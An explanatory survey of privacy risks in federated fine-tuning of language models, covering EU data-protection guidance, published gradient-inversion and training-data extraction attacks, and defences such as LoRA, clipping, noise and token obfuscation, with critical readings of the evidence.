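The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. In their 2025 paper, AEPD and the EDPS warn against assuming that either the updates or the resulting model are anonymous, and recommend a case-by-case assessment when the system is first set up. They expect reconstructing training data from updates to be difficult and to work for only a fraction of the data, and consider sharing updates less risky than sharing the data itself. The paper is a technical briefing and does not set out official EDPS policy.

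*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main guidance for finished models. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone, using means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract personal data about the people in its training data or obtain it through queries. An update from one person's phone would have difficulty meeting this standard with respect to the server, which can turn the update into a model trained on that person's text alone.

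Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, from July 2026, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on who could identify the person. The draft was open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). One sign that data may not be anonymous is an inference about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests and that depends on the data instead of on general knowledge. A server's inference from an update that a known user is in debt would meet this description, but learning from the finished model that many users ask about debt would not.

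Under the draft, totals can be personal data if some technique can reveal information about one person from them, so secure aggregation alone does not settle whether they are. The EDPB also treats contractual promises only as a complement to technical measures, so an operator could not rely solely on a promise never to inspect the updates. If a company runs the server on behalf of a hospital, it has to judge the data from the hospital's perspective, so updates that let the hospital identify patients are personal data for the company too.

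When a model retains personal data and a company other than its developer deploys it, the EDPB expects regulators to look at whether that company checked that the developer had not trained the model on unlawfully processed data. The company would still have to make this check if the training text stayed on clients' devices, because the developer still used that text to train the model.

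## Can the server reconstruct conversations from the updates it receives?

The server can reconstruct text almost word for word when an update comes from one training step on a small amount of text. *DAGER* (2024), for example, recovered batches of up to 128 short sentences from Llama 2's gradients. Reconstruction is harder in ordinary federated fine-tuning, because clients take several steps on longer texts and send back only small adapters. Few experiments have tested those conditions together.

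Reconstructing training data from model updates is called gradient inversion. Most of these attacks assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives.

### Why a gradient contains its text

Updates to a language model's embedding layer can reveal which words a client's conversations contain, but not their order. This layer is a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Training on a message about insulin changes the row for "insulin" and leaves most other rows unchanged. Some models, including GPT-2, also use this table to score possible next tokens. Every row then changes a little, because training lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens, but the rows of tokens that occurred still stand out. Clients can prevent this leak by not training the embedding layer, as is normal with LoRA.

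A second leak comes from the layers that clients do train. Suppose a layer multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for that token. Over a batch of $T$ tokens, the gradient for the weights is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\delta_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

Each row of $G$ is a weighted sum of the input vectors. With a single token, every row is a multiple of that token's vector. If $x = (2,1,0)$ and $\delta = (0.1,-0.3)$, the rows are $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.6,-0.3,0)$. Anyone with the embedding table can look up the token whose vector is proportional to these rows.

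With two tokens, say $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, each row is a mix of the two vectors, so all the rows lie in the plane that the vectors span. A token outside that plane, such as $(1,0,1)$, was not in the text. A third token outside the plane would make the rows fill the whole three-dimensional space, so every token in the vocabulary would pass the test.

Real layers use longer vectors, so the test can handle many more tokens. The smallest GPT-2 uses vectors of 768 numbers. One example in *DAGER* has a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, so its gradient spans at most 391 of the 768 dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction has on average 49 per cent of its squared length outside such a subspace, while the vector of a token from the batch has none, apart from rounding errors. With 750 tokens the average would be 2 per cent, and with 768 the test would stop working.

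The server can use the first layer's update to find which tokens occurred and the second layer's to find their order. At the second layer, each token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, so a wrong sequence gives a vector outside that layer's subspace. In the batch of 32 sentences, the first-layer test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second-layer test left only the correct 32.

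An attacker can rebuild a text from left to right because chat models process text in that direction. In encoder models such as BERT, each token's vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test entire sentences, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with sentence length.

### From guesswork to exact recovery

The earliest attacks did not use this structure. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han started from random input, computed the gradient it would produce, and adjusted the input until that gradient matched the one the client had sent. This works well for images, whose pixels can change gradually, but badly for text, because there is no token halfway between "dose" and "court". TAG (2021) refined the matching, and LAMP (2022) used a language model to favour fluent text.

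The researchers behind *DAGER* ran both methods on GPT-2 with sentences from film reviews. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores (shared words) for the recovered text:

| Sentences in the batch | TAG | LAMP | DAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 31.4 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 100.0 |
| 32 | – | – | 98.0 |
| 64 | – | – | 2.8 |

The attack's score collapses between 32 and 64 sentences because of the limit on width. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters has vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the same attack scored 99.7 on 128 of these sentences. Larger models tend to leak more because they are wider. Length alone does not prevent recovery. With GPT-2, the attack perfectly recovered a 512-token extract from a court document.

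### Dropout and larger batches

Earlier attacks often depended on training settings that made reconstruction easier. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) found that the code for these attacks commonly switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and so disturbs the gradient. The paper's own attack, GRAB, estimates which parts dropout disabled while it reconstructs the text. It also works with a frozen embedding layer and does not need to know how long each text is. GRAB recovered up to 92.9 per cent of the private text, and in these practical settings it beat the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points. The results show that dropout is a weak defence, but they give little evidence about chat models because the tests used BERT and its relative RoBERTa on classification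 tasks.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attacked larger batches of long texts. Their method first assembles many plausible sentences, then picks the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. They tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and compared it with their own version of DAGER:

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER, words | SOMP, words | DAGER, word pairs | SOMP, word pairs |
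|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 98.3 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 | 39.2 | 73.5 |

ROUGE-2, which measures matching word pairs, is the better guide to reconstruction, because any two long reviews share many common words. For 16 reviews, Li and Li report scores of 76.4 for SOMP and 31.6 for DAGER. They label these scores ROUGE-L, but they are probably ROUGE-2, because their ROUGE-L scores for four and eight reviews are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in their appendix.

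SOMP still recovered some text from 128 reviews. It also worked in five languages without adjustment, although French was harder than English. With the much smaller GPT-2, a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, so computing time would not deter a server operator interested in one particular client.

### Noise and rounding

DAGER's test is sensitive to small disturbances, because noise pushes real tokens slightly outside the subspace. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, dropped the pass-or-fail test. Their attack adjusts each token's vector until it lies as close as possible to the subspaces of 15 layers, so that many weak signals add up. They tested it on Gemma 3, a chat model with four billion parameters, using passages of 16 tokens and adding random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the gradient. These are TIGER's ROUGE-1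 scores:

| Passages in the batch | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero at every noise level tested. A defence that stops one attack may therefore do little against another. However, TIGER's lowest scores are probably weak evidence that it recovered the text. On an encoder model, LAMP scored about 23 on batches of 16 passages with or without noise, so a score near 20 may reflect little more than common words.

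Kalikman and colleagues also found that Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about its fine-tuning data hardly changed until the noise exceeded $10^{-2}$. They tested the attacks only with noise up to $10^{-3}$, so clients could apparently add ten times the highest noise level in those tests without losing much accuracy. However, multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure and may miss damage to the quality of longer answers.

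The effect of a given noise level varies between models because it depends on the size of the gradients. At a noise level of $10^{-4}$, SOMP's score fell to 26.7 on GPT-2 with a single sentence, while TIGER still scored 94.1 on Gemma.

With 16-bit gradients, Kalikman and colleagues found that DAGER scored zero and TIGER 94.5. The original DAGER paper had reported a score above 99 with 16-bit versions of Llama 3. The two tests used different models and may have used different number formats. DAGER also uses fixed thresholds to decide whether a vector lies in the subspace, so settings that suit one model may fail on another.

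Many short texts are harder to recover than one long text of the same total length. With noise of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, TIGER scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens and 39.7 on eight passages of 16 tokens each. One long conversation may therefore be more exposed than a collection of short questions.

### Do LoRA adapters leak less?

Clients that train only adapters send much less information. In the notation used earlier, a LoRA layer adds $BAx$ to the frozen layer's output. If $G$ is the gradient that the full weight matrix would have had, the adapter's two gradients are

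$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = B^{\top}G, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}$$

At rank 16, the gradient of $A$ has only 16 rows, each a mixture of all the input vectors in the batch. Once the batch has more than 16 tokens (about a dozen words), the rows no longer span all the inputs, and the test rejects real tokens along with false ones. *DAGER* obtained its high LoRA scores, 94 to 95, at rank 256.

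These limits apply to one test on one layer, so they do not prove that recovery is impossible. If clients put rank-16 adapters on two matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, an update has about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 megabytes at 16 bits each. The text used to compute it might be 48,000 tokens, about 90 kilobytes. The update is large enough to determine the text many times over, but it is not known whether anyone can reconstruct the text from it.

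A dishonest server can get around the limit. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) assume that the server supplies and has altered both the base model and the adapters. The altered layers pass each token's vector along almost unchanged, and each column of $B$ receives a gradient dominated by the token at one position. With rank 4, the server can then recover four tokens per layer, or 16 from four layers. The attack recovered 16-token texts perfectly or almost perfectly from several models, including RoBERTa. With 64 texts in a batch, it still recovered 42 to 52 per cent of the tokens.

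The altered model is useless for its real task, but Sami and colleagues argue that users may not notice because training runs in the background and the attack needs only one round. Clients could block this version of the attack by getting the base model from a public source and checking that it matches the published copy.

### Which conditions hold in real fine-tuning?

FedLLM-Bench, the benchmark with real ChatGPT conversations, is a reasonable model of federated fine-tuning. Its single-turn run differs from most of the attack experiments:

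| Condition | Most attack experiments | FedLLM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that clients train | All or most | LoRA adapters of rank 16 |
| Local steps per update | 1 | 10 |
| Texts behind one update | 1 to 128 | Up to 160 |
| Typical text | A sentence or a film review | A question and ChatGPT's answer |

Extra local steps added little protection in tests of two attacks, DAGER and SOMP. *DAGER* tested a GPT-2 client that trained on 16 sentences, four at a time, for ten passes. The server saw only the sum of the 40 steps, but the attack still scored 95.4, and it scored 96.0 after twenty passes. Li and Li got nearly the same results with SOMP. If the embedding layer is frozen, the inputs to the first layer never change, so repeated passes over the same sentences add no new directions to the update. Raising the learning rate fivefold hid more of the text, lowering DAGER's score to 84.2.

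Training on more text in each update protects clients better. If each of the 160 samples in FedLLM-Bench has 300 tokens, one update covers 48,000 tokens, about 12 times the width of Llama 2, so DAGER's exact test would fail even if clients trained all the weights. SOMP does not need an exact match, but the largest batch of long texts it was tested on was 128 reviews from a single step.

A server might still recover a client's vocabulary after whole sentences have become unrecoverable. Llama models handle word order inside the attention calculation, so a repeated token enters the first layer as the same vector, and only different tokens add directions. A client with 48,000 tokens might use only a few thousand different ones. The possibility of recovering vocabulary is inferred from the formula for $G$, not from an experiment, and assumes that clients train full weight matrices.

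The optimiser also matters. Because Adam rescales each weight's step, its first step moves nearly every weight by about the same amount, up or down. The update then lacks the simple structure that DAGER and TIGER rely on. The multi-step results above come from plain gradient steps. Sami and colleagues found that one step of Adam did not weaken their attack, but they had altered the model in advance.

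Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so an honest server gets only the equivalent of a gradient from one larger batch. With ten clients of 160 samples each, that batch would contain 1,600 texts. Even if the server recovered a conversation, it would not know which client it came from unless the text identified the writer. But a dishonest server could send working adapters to one client and zeros to the others, so that only that client's update carries information. Sami and colleagues recovered 16-token texts in full this way, from sums over 25 and 100 clients. Clients could detect this attack by checking that they all received the same adapters.

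In these experiments, the most realistic clients are those with very little text, such as a phone that trains a whole small model on a few messages. Large clients that train small adapters for many Adam steps are much further from any setup that researchers have successfully attacked with an honest server. These large clients appear safe only because no attack has worked on them yet, and from 2024 to 2026 attacks overcame dropout, larger batches and moderate noise.

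### Defences and their cost

Some defences that take little compute remove part of the gradient. Freezing the embedding layer stops text from leaking through that layer's gradient, but not through the gradients of other layers. Pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, had no effect on MineGrad even when it removed 99 per cent of the entries, because the altered model concentrates the text in a few large ones.

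Clipping shrinks an update that exceeds a set size. Clipping gradients at 1 stopped MineGrad, and Sami and colleagues suggest that it could be a better defence than noise. Against an honest server, clipping without added noise should do little to stop DAGER or TIGER, because clipping a whole update multiplies every entry by the same number and leaves the subspace unchanged. Neither Li and Li nor Kalikman and colleagues tested this. Differential privacy combines clipping with noise calibrated to give a formal guarantee, but it reduces the model's quality.

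Clients can also change the text before training on it. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called GHOST, which replaces every token with one that has a similar embedding but a different meaning. GHOST lists each token's close neighbours in the embedding space and discards those likely to mean the same thing, including other forms of the same word, such as "go" for "went". It then picks the combination of substitutes that keeps the model's internal activations closest to those for the original text. Even an attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly recovers only the substitutes.

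The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2 per cent of the original tokens, and the defence also held up against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Feng and colleagues tested 21 models, from BERT to Llama, on classification and text generation. With the defence, classifiers reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of up to 0.92, and text generators reached perplexities as low as 5.45. Feng and colleagues describe both as comparable to fine-tuning on the original text, but these are the best results, and other models or datasets may lose more quality.

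GHOST could reduce model quality more for clients with a theme of their own. Keeping activations similar may be enough for a model to learn whether a review is positive, because the label does not change. But a hospital that wants to teach a model the name and dose of a new drug needs those exact words in the training text, and GHOST is designed to replace them. The substitutes may also fail to hide a client's subject, because the update still has to teach the model nearly the same thing. The main tests measure word recovery, not whether a server could still tell that a client writes about an illness. GHOST was also designed for clients that share a gradient after every step, and its results don't show how well it works over many local steps.

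## Can other clients or later users extract conversations from the trained model?

Anyone who can prompt a federated model can extract some of its training text, but usually only a small part unless a passage occurs many times. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, gave a federated model the first 80 per cent of emails it had trained on, and it completed about 1.5 per cent of them almost word for word. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, report that one client recovered up to 56.6 per cent of another client's personal details. The model could already produce most of those details before the clients trained it.

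### Why averaging leaves memorised text in the model

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it and could not have worked it out from general knowledge. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that models often memorise rare details unrelated to their task while they are still improving on text they have not seen. Next-token training encourages this because a model can lower its loss on a phone number only by learning the digits.

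Many researchers have expected federated training to make memorisation and leakage less likely. Sani and colleagues argued that it does so by giving the model access to data it would otherwise never see. Another common argument is that averaging the clients' models keeps what the clients have in common and removes what is particular to one of them.

Averaging does cancel changes that point in opposite directions. But a phone number that appears in one client's text is like the rare drug name in the earlier example. No other client's text contradicts it, so averaging only slows the learning down. Suppose one of $K$ equally weighted clients learns the number completely in every round, and the others leave the relevant weights alone. After $T$ rounds the shared model has covered this share of the distance:

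$$1-\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^{T}$$

After five rounds, the share is 87 per cent with three clients and 5 per cent with 100. Real clients disturb each other's weights, so the true shares should be lower, but a federation of a few institutions dilutes a secret far less than one of many phones. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measured a related effect on images. The sum of the clients' updates revealed less about each client's data as the number of clients grew, even when their data differed.

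Other clients have better access than later users. A client receives the shared model's weights in every round it joins and can prompt the model with its own documents. A later user may have only a chat window, and a chat-trained model rarely continues a document. This protection is weak because prompts that push a model out of its usual answering style can increase leakage by orders of magnitude, according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026).

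### Planted phrases in a small model

The best evidence that federation reduces memorisation comes from a Google experiment on a next-word predictor for phones, reported in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020). Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues planted 90 phrases of five random words, such as "dns scoring investigate compact auto", in Stack Overflow posts. They divided the posts among 392,000 simulated users with about 2,000 words each. Each phrase appeared in the data of 4 to 103 users.

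In the stricter of two tests, the model was given the first word of a planted phrase, and the phrase counted as extracted if a search for the most likely continuation returned it. In the looser test, the model only had to rate the planted phrase as more likely than two million random ones.

| How the model was trained | Extracted from the first word | Rated above all random phrases |
|---|---|---|
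| Shuffled text, ordinary training | 42–45 of 90 | 52–54 of 90 |
| Shuffled text, FedAvg | 56–58 | 65–69 |
| Text grouped by user, ordinary training | 19–39 | 37–51 |
| Text grouped by user, FedAvg | 0–2 | 19–26 |

On shuffled text, FedAvg increased the number of extracted phrases from about 43 to about 57. The number fell almost to zero only when FedAvg was combined with keeping each user's text together. The published version, *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning* (2021), attributes the largest effect to grouping by user.

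Dilution probably explains much of this. The server averaged updates from 500 to 5,000 users per round. If one user in 5,000 has a phrase in their data, even the largest rounds include about one such user on average, with 1/5,000 of the total weight. The stricter test extracted only phrases that were shared by one user in 5,000 and had replaced everything those users wrote.

The setting differs greatly from today's federated fine-tuning. The model had 1.3 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a small chat model, and it was trained across thousands of clients, while a federation of hospitals or companies has a handful.

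### Prompting with one client's text to find another's

Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested a federation of three clients with different subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, with three billion parameters, for three rounds of FedAvg. Each client had 27,000 training examples, and the researchers repeated the experiment with four tasks:

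- **Dialogue:** real exchanges between patients and doctors, divided by medical specialty.
- **Summarisation:** writing titles for abstracts in astrophysics, condensed matter physics or mathematics.
- **Question answering:** biomedical questions, divided into animal studies, studies that include middle-aged people and other human studies.
- **Classification:** labelling sentences from medical abstracts.

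They prompted the shared model with the first 30 tokens of a client's text and compared the output with text from all three clients. A plagiarism detector looked for copied wording, paraphrases and shared ideas. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced a match. The last two columns compare the federated model with a centralised one, counting matches with any client's text.

| Task | Same client's text | Another client's text | Any client, federated | Any client, centralised |
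|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 1.53 | 1.45 | 3.99 | 3.42 |
| Question answering | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.92 | 2.15 |
| Summarisation | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The classification model produced no matches, because its answers are a word or two long and the detector needs at least 50 characters.

Federated training did not clearly reduce the number of matches. Compared with centralised training, it produced more matches on dialogue and question answering but fewer on summarisation. Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern.

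These matches are weak evidence that the model memorised anyone's text. None of the dialogue matches with Qwen2.5 was a word-for-word copy, and about four in five were paraphrases detected with low confidence. The examples of copied wording are also unremarkable. In one, the model's output and a message from another client's patient both mention high blood pressure, high cholesterol and triglycerides, which a model could write without having seen the message. Udsa and colleagues did not run the test on the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many matches would have occurred without it.

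Two other results suggest that the test mostly detects ordinary similarity. Memorised passages are usually easier to extract with a longer prompt or after more training on them. Here, lengthening the prompt from 10 to 100 tokens reduced matches with another client's dialogues from 1.99 to 1.15 per cent, and more rounds of training made no consistent difference. A long prompt describes one patient in detail, so the output is less likely to resemble what a different patient wrote.

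FedProx, which penalises clients for moving away from the shared model, increased matches with another client's text on question answering, from 0.81 to 2.15 per cent for Qwen2.5 and from 1.38 to 7.89 per cent for Llama 3.2. This is surprising because smaller movements should leave less room for memorising. One possible reason, which the study does not test, is that the FedProx runs learned more from the same number of rounds. On the classification task, Qwen2.5 reached 80 per cent accuracy with FedProx and 51 per cent with FedAvg.

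### Why the two studies disagree

Udsa and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Thakkar and colleagues because planted phrases look nothing like the rest of the training data, whereas their own test uses ordinary text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues also used ordinary text, from Chinese legal documents, in a preliminary experiment. They prompted models with the beginnings of training examples and counted the edits needed to turn the output into the real continuation. Federated models reproduced the text less accurately than a centralised model, but more accurately than a model without fine-tuning.

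How strictly a test defines memorisation seems to matter more. Federation usually reduces exact or nearly exact copying but has no clear effect on loose resemblance, as expected from averaging. All three medical clients have patients who complain of high blood pressure in similar words, so averaging preserves those phrases. A random phrase or an unusual sentence belongs to only one client, so the other clients' updates dilute it.

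### Personal details in court records

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues simulated five courts that fine-tuned a shared model with LoRA for ten rounds. They assigned documents to clients by clustering their embeddings, so each client had its own mix of subjects. One client then tried to recover names, addresses, birthdays and other personal details from the others' records. It followed the training protocol and used only the shared model and its own files:

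1. The attacker finds every personal detail in its own documents and takes the 50 tokens that come before it. These might be the opening of a judgment, up to the words "Plaintiff:".
2. It prompts the shared model with each of these fragments 15 times and records the first ten tokens of each answer.
3. The researchers check whether any answer begins with a detail from the target client's files.

Using about 71,000 fragments as prompts, the attack recovered between 20 and 31 per cent of the target's 8,870 details, depending on the model. When the attacker also used every shorter version of each fragment, about three million prompts in all, the attack recovered 56.2 per cent from Qwen1, a Chinese model with eight billion parameters. Further fine-tuning on the attacker's own records raised this to 56.6 per cent. The recovered details were mostly addresses, birthdays and names, but included no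 medication records, which are usually too long to reproduce exactly.

Many of these hits could be lucky guesses. Sixty years contain only about 22,000 possible birthdays, and the largest attack made 45 million queries. A model that has learned where a birthday goes in a judgment will produce many real ones by chance. The hits exclude details that also appeared in the attacker's own documents, but that does not rule out guessing.

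Three other checks are more informative. In the first, the researchers replaced every labelled detail in the training data with asterisks and trained the model again. Coverage fell only from 22.9 to 22.7 per cent. They attribute this to details that the labelling missed and to public court records in the model's original training data. Either way, the model could produce most of these details without seeing them in the clients' files.

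The researchers also ran the attack on the original models, before any federated training:

| Model and prompts | Only the fine-tuned model found it | Only the original model found it | Both found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1, 71,000 fragments | 682 | 518 | 1,801 |
| Qwen1, all shorter versions too | 554 | 308 | 4,611 |
| Baichuan2, 71,000 fragments | 407 | 405 | 2,161 |

Hu and colleagues treat the first column of numbers as proof of memorisation during federated training, but the original models also found hundreds of details that the fine-tuned ones missed. Because the answers are random samples, each of two runs will recover some details the other misses, even if neither model has memorised more. With the largest set of prompts, the original Qwen1 recovered 4,919 of the target's details, or 55 per cent. Fine-tuning added a net 246 details, or 2.8 percentage points, for Qwen1 and a net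 two details for Baichuan2.

After a single round, the attack recovered 26 per cent from Llama 2 and 23 per cent from OLMo2. Neither model's original training included Chinese legal documents, so they are unlikely to have seen these records before. However, one round could be enough to teach a model the format of a judgment and the kinds of names and dates that belong in it.

The attacker cannot tell which client a detail came from, or whether it is real. With 71,000 fragments, about one in 520 of Qwen1's answers matched something in the target's files, and with the largest set of fragments, about one in 9,000 did. The researchers could pick out the matches because they had the target's data, but a real attacker would have only a long list of plausible names and dates. A correct name also reveals little unless the attacker learns which case it belongs to.

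### Comparing the shared model between rounds

Guo and colleagues tested whether a model will continue a private document, which is a more direct threat. Four clients fine-tuned all the weights of Llama models for 60 rounds of 200 local steps each. They used emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit comments or US legal cases, and no client trained on the same example more than once.

After each round, the researchers gave the model the first 80 per cent of 100 training texts and compared its completions with the real endings. They counted a text as almost perfectly reconstructed if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.95. These are the percentages for the email data:

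| Rounds | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 31–40 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 51–60 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Leakage grew with model size and training time. In the 30 per cent of texts that it reconstructed best, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly filled in 14 of 84 personal details, such as names and phone numbers, after three rounds of training, and 44 of 118 after 60 rounds.

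The researchers also prompted the 8-billion-parameter model with only the marker that opens a text, giving it no information about the emails. Four of the 30 samples it wrote contained sensitive information that exactly matched a real email.

The email results probably overstate the risk to ordinary conversations. Several of the published examples are automated messages or company-wide announcements, such as order confirmations and holiday party invitations. The model may have seen many near-copies of these, even though it trained on each email only once. The test texts also came from the round that had just finished, when memorization was strongest. A later user has only the final model, which may have partly forgotten text from the early rounds.

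Another client can also use the earlier versions of the model. If a token became more likely between two rounds, some client probably trained on text that contains it. The researchers' improved attack multiplies the current probability $\pi_T(v)$ of each likely token $v$ by a weight that depends on the change:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(v) \;\propto\; \pi_T(v)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\pi_T(v)-\pi_{T-1}(v)}{\tau}\Big)$$

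Suppose the model is completing "The meeting is on". In the last round, the probability of "Monday" stayed at 0.40, while that of "Thursday" rose from 0.20 to 0.30. With $\tau = 0.1$, the weight is 1 for "Monday" and about 2.7 for "Thursday". After weighting, "Thursday" is about twice as likely as "Monday", although "Monday" is more likely under the current model alone.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, this increased leakage on the completion task by 13.4 per cent according to the paper's results section, or 21.4 per cent according to its introduction. It helped less on Reddit comments, which are short and contain few distinctive names. Secure aggregation does not prevent the attack, because the attack uses only the shared models that every client receives.

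The study has no centralised baseline, so it shows that federated models leak but not whether they leak less than other models.

### Which defences worked

Guo and colleagues tried several defences and found that each reduced leakage but made the model learn less from the data:

- **LoRA:** The 1- and 3-billion models leaked little when clients trained only rank-32 adapters, but their training loss stayed high. The 13-billion model still leaked soon after training began.
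- **A penalty on changes in the model's predictions:** Stronger penalties reduced leakage further, but the model then had trouble fitting the data.
- **Noise for differential privacy:** Leakage fell significantly, at the cost of higher loss.
- **Starting from a safety-trained model:** This leaked less than the ordinary version, but still leaked, especially when the attacker compared rounds.

Training loss overstates how much these defences harm the model. Memorising an email lowers the loss, so a defence that prevents memorisation will raise it even if the model is just as useful.

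Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, used three clients with different kinds of medical training data: multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, and flashcards. The researchers added real clinical records from 296 patients, repeating 30 per cent of the records ten times. After five rounds, they prompted each model with part of a record and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens. They measured usefulness separately, with medical exam questions.

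LoRA reduced memorisation by up to ten times compared with training all the weights, with little change in accuracy. Llama 2 7B reached 49.3 per cent accuracy with LoRA and 51.1 per cent with full training. Before fine-tuning, the models reproduced fewer than 0.06 per cent of the records exactly, so they almost certainly learned the records from the clients. Memorisation increased with every round. It was usually lower than in centralised training, but Llama 2 memorised slightly more in federated training when clients trained all its weights.

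The size of the adapter matters a great deal for repeated text. These figures are for centralised training with a 3-billion Llama model:

| LoRA rank | Reproduced exactly, record seen once | Reproduced exactly, record repeated ten times | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

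A federation that uses LoRA with rank 16, like the one in FedLLM-Bench, therefore gets substantial protection as a side effect. This protection is not guaranteed, because it also depends on the learning rate and the base model. For example, LoRA helped less with Mistral than with Llama 2, although both have seven billion parameters.

Other methods that need little extra computation reduced memorisation further. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model never trains on a complete passage. When Bossy and colleagues combined it with LoRA and left out about a third of the tokens, the share of repeated records that the model copied closely fell from 29.2 to 4.3 per cent, and accuracy stayed at about 55 per cent. Lowering the gradient clipping limit to a ten-thousandth of its usual value cut the share from 42.4 to 9.3 per cent without reducing accuracy.

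Earlier results were less encouraging. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022) used planted text to test a range of defences that have no formal guarantees. Most were largely ineffective, and the main exception was L2 regularisation, which keeps the model's weights small. Differential privacy reliably prevented memorisation but made the model worse.

### Does a thematic split make leakage worse?

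No experiment has split the same text both by theme and at random and compared how much a fine-tuned chat model reveals in each case. Hu and colleagues came closest with a preliminary experiment that included both IID and non-IID clients, but they report an average over all the federated runs. Bossy and colleagues tested only non-IID clients, which they called the best case for memorisation on the basis of the planted-phrase study.

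The planted-phrase study measured a large benefit from keeping each user's text together. But its phrases were random words unrelated to what the users wrote about, so the result shows the effect of few clients having a secret, not of clients having different subjects.

Some evidence suggests that clients find it harder to extract each other's text when their themes differ, apparently because their own documents are then less useful as prompts. In Udsa and colleagues' study, prompts from one scientific field produced matches with another field's abstracts about a seventh as often as with their own field's. For the medical dialogues, whose subjects overlap more, the two rates were almost equal. Different themes would not stop an attacker who knows the target's subject and can write suitable prompts or copy them from public documents.

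The other effects of a thematic split are inferences, and most of them suggest more leakage. An attacker could use themes to work out whose data they have found. The client in the court experiment could not tell which court a name came from, but if a federation has only one hospital, any clinical note the model reproduces almost certainly came from there. In a federation of two, like the Italian government offices in *GuidaPA*, each client knows that any text it doesn't recognise must be either the other's or invented.

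One person's conversations are also likely to repeat the same facts, such as an employer, a child's name or an illness. Bossy and colleagues found that repetition greatly increases memorisation. Dilution counteracts this if the person's phone is one of thousands of clients. None of the four studies from 2025 had more than five clients, so it is unknown which effect is stronger for chat models.

Some remedies for thematic differences may also increase leakage. If the server averages a client's model with those of two similar clients instead of eleven varied ones, that client's text has four times the weight in the resulting model. Training a separate expert on each owner's text concentrates the text further. FlexOlmo's maths expert alone reproduced more of its owner's text than the merged model did.

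## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost when clients differ?

Differential privacy guarantees that a model would have turned out almost the same if any one message, person or institution had been missing from the training data. The resulting loss in model quality is acceptable only when many clients take part. Google trains keyboard models this way with at least 6,500 phones in each round. A hundred clients, each with its own theme, are far too few. The best-known experiment that seems to show otherwise provides much weaker privacy than its description suggests.

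### The definition

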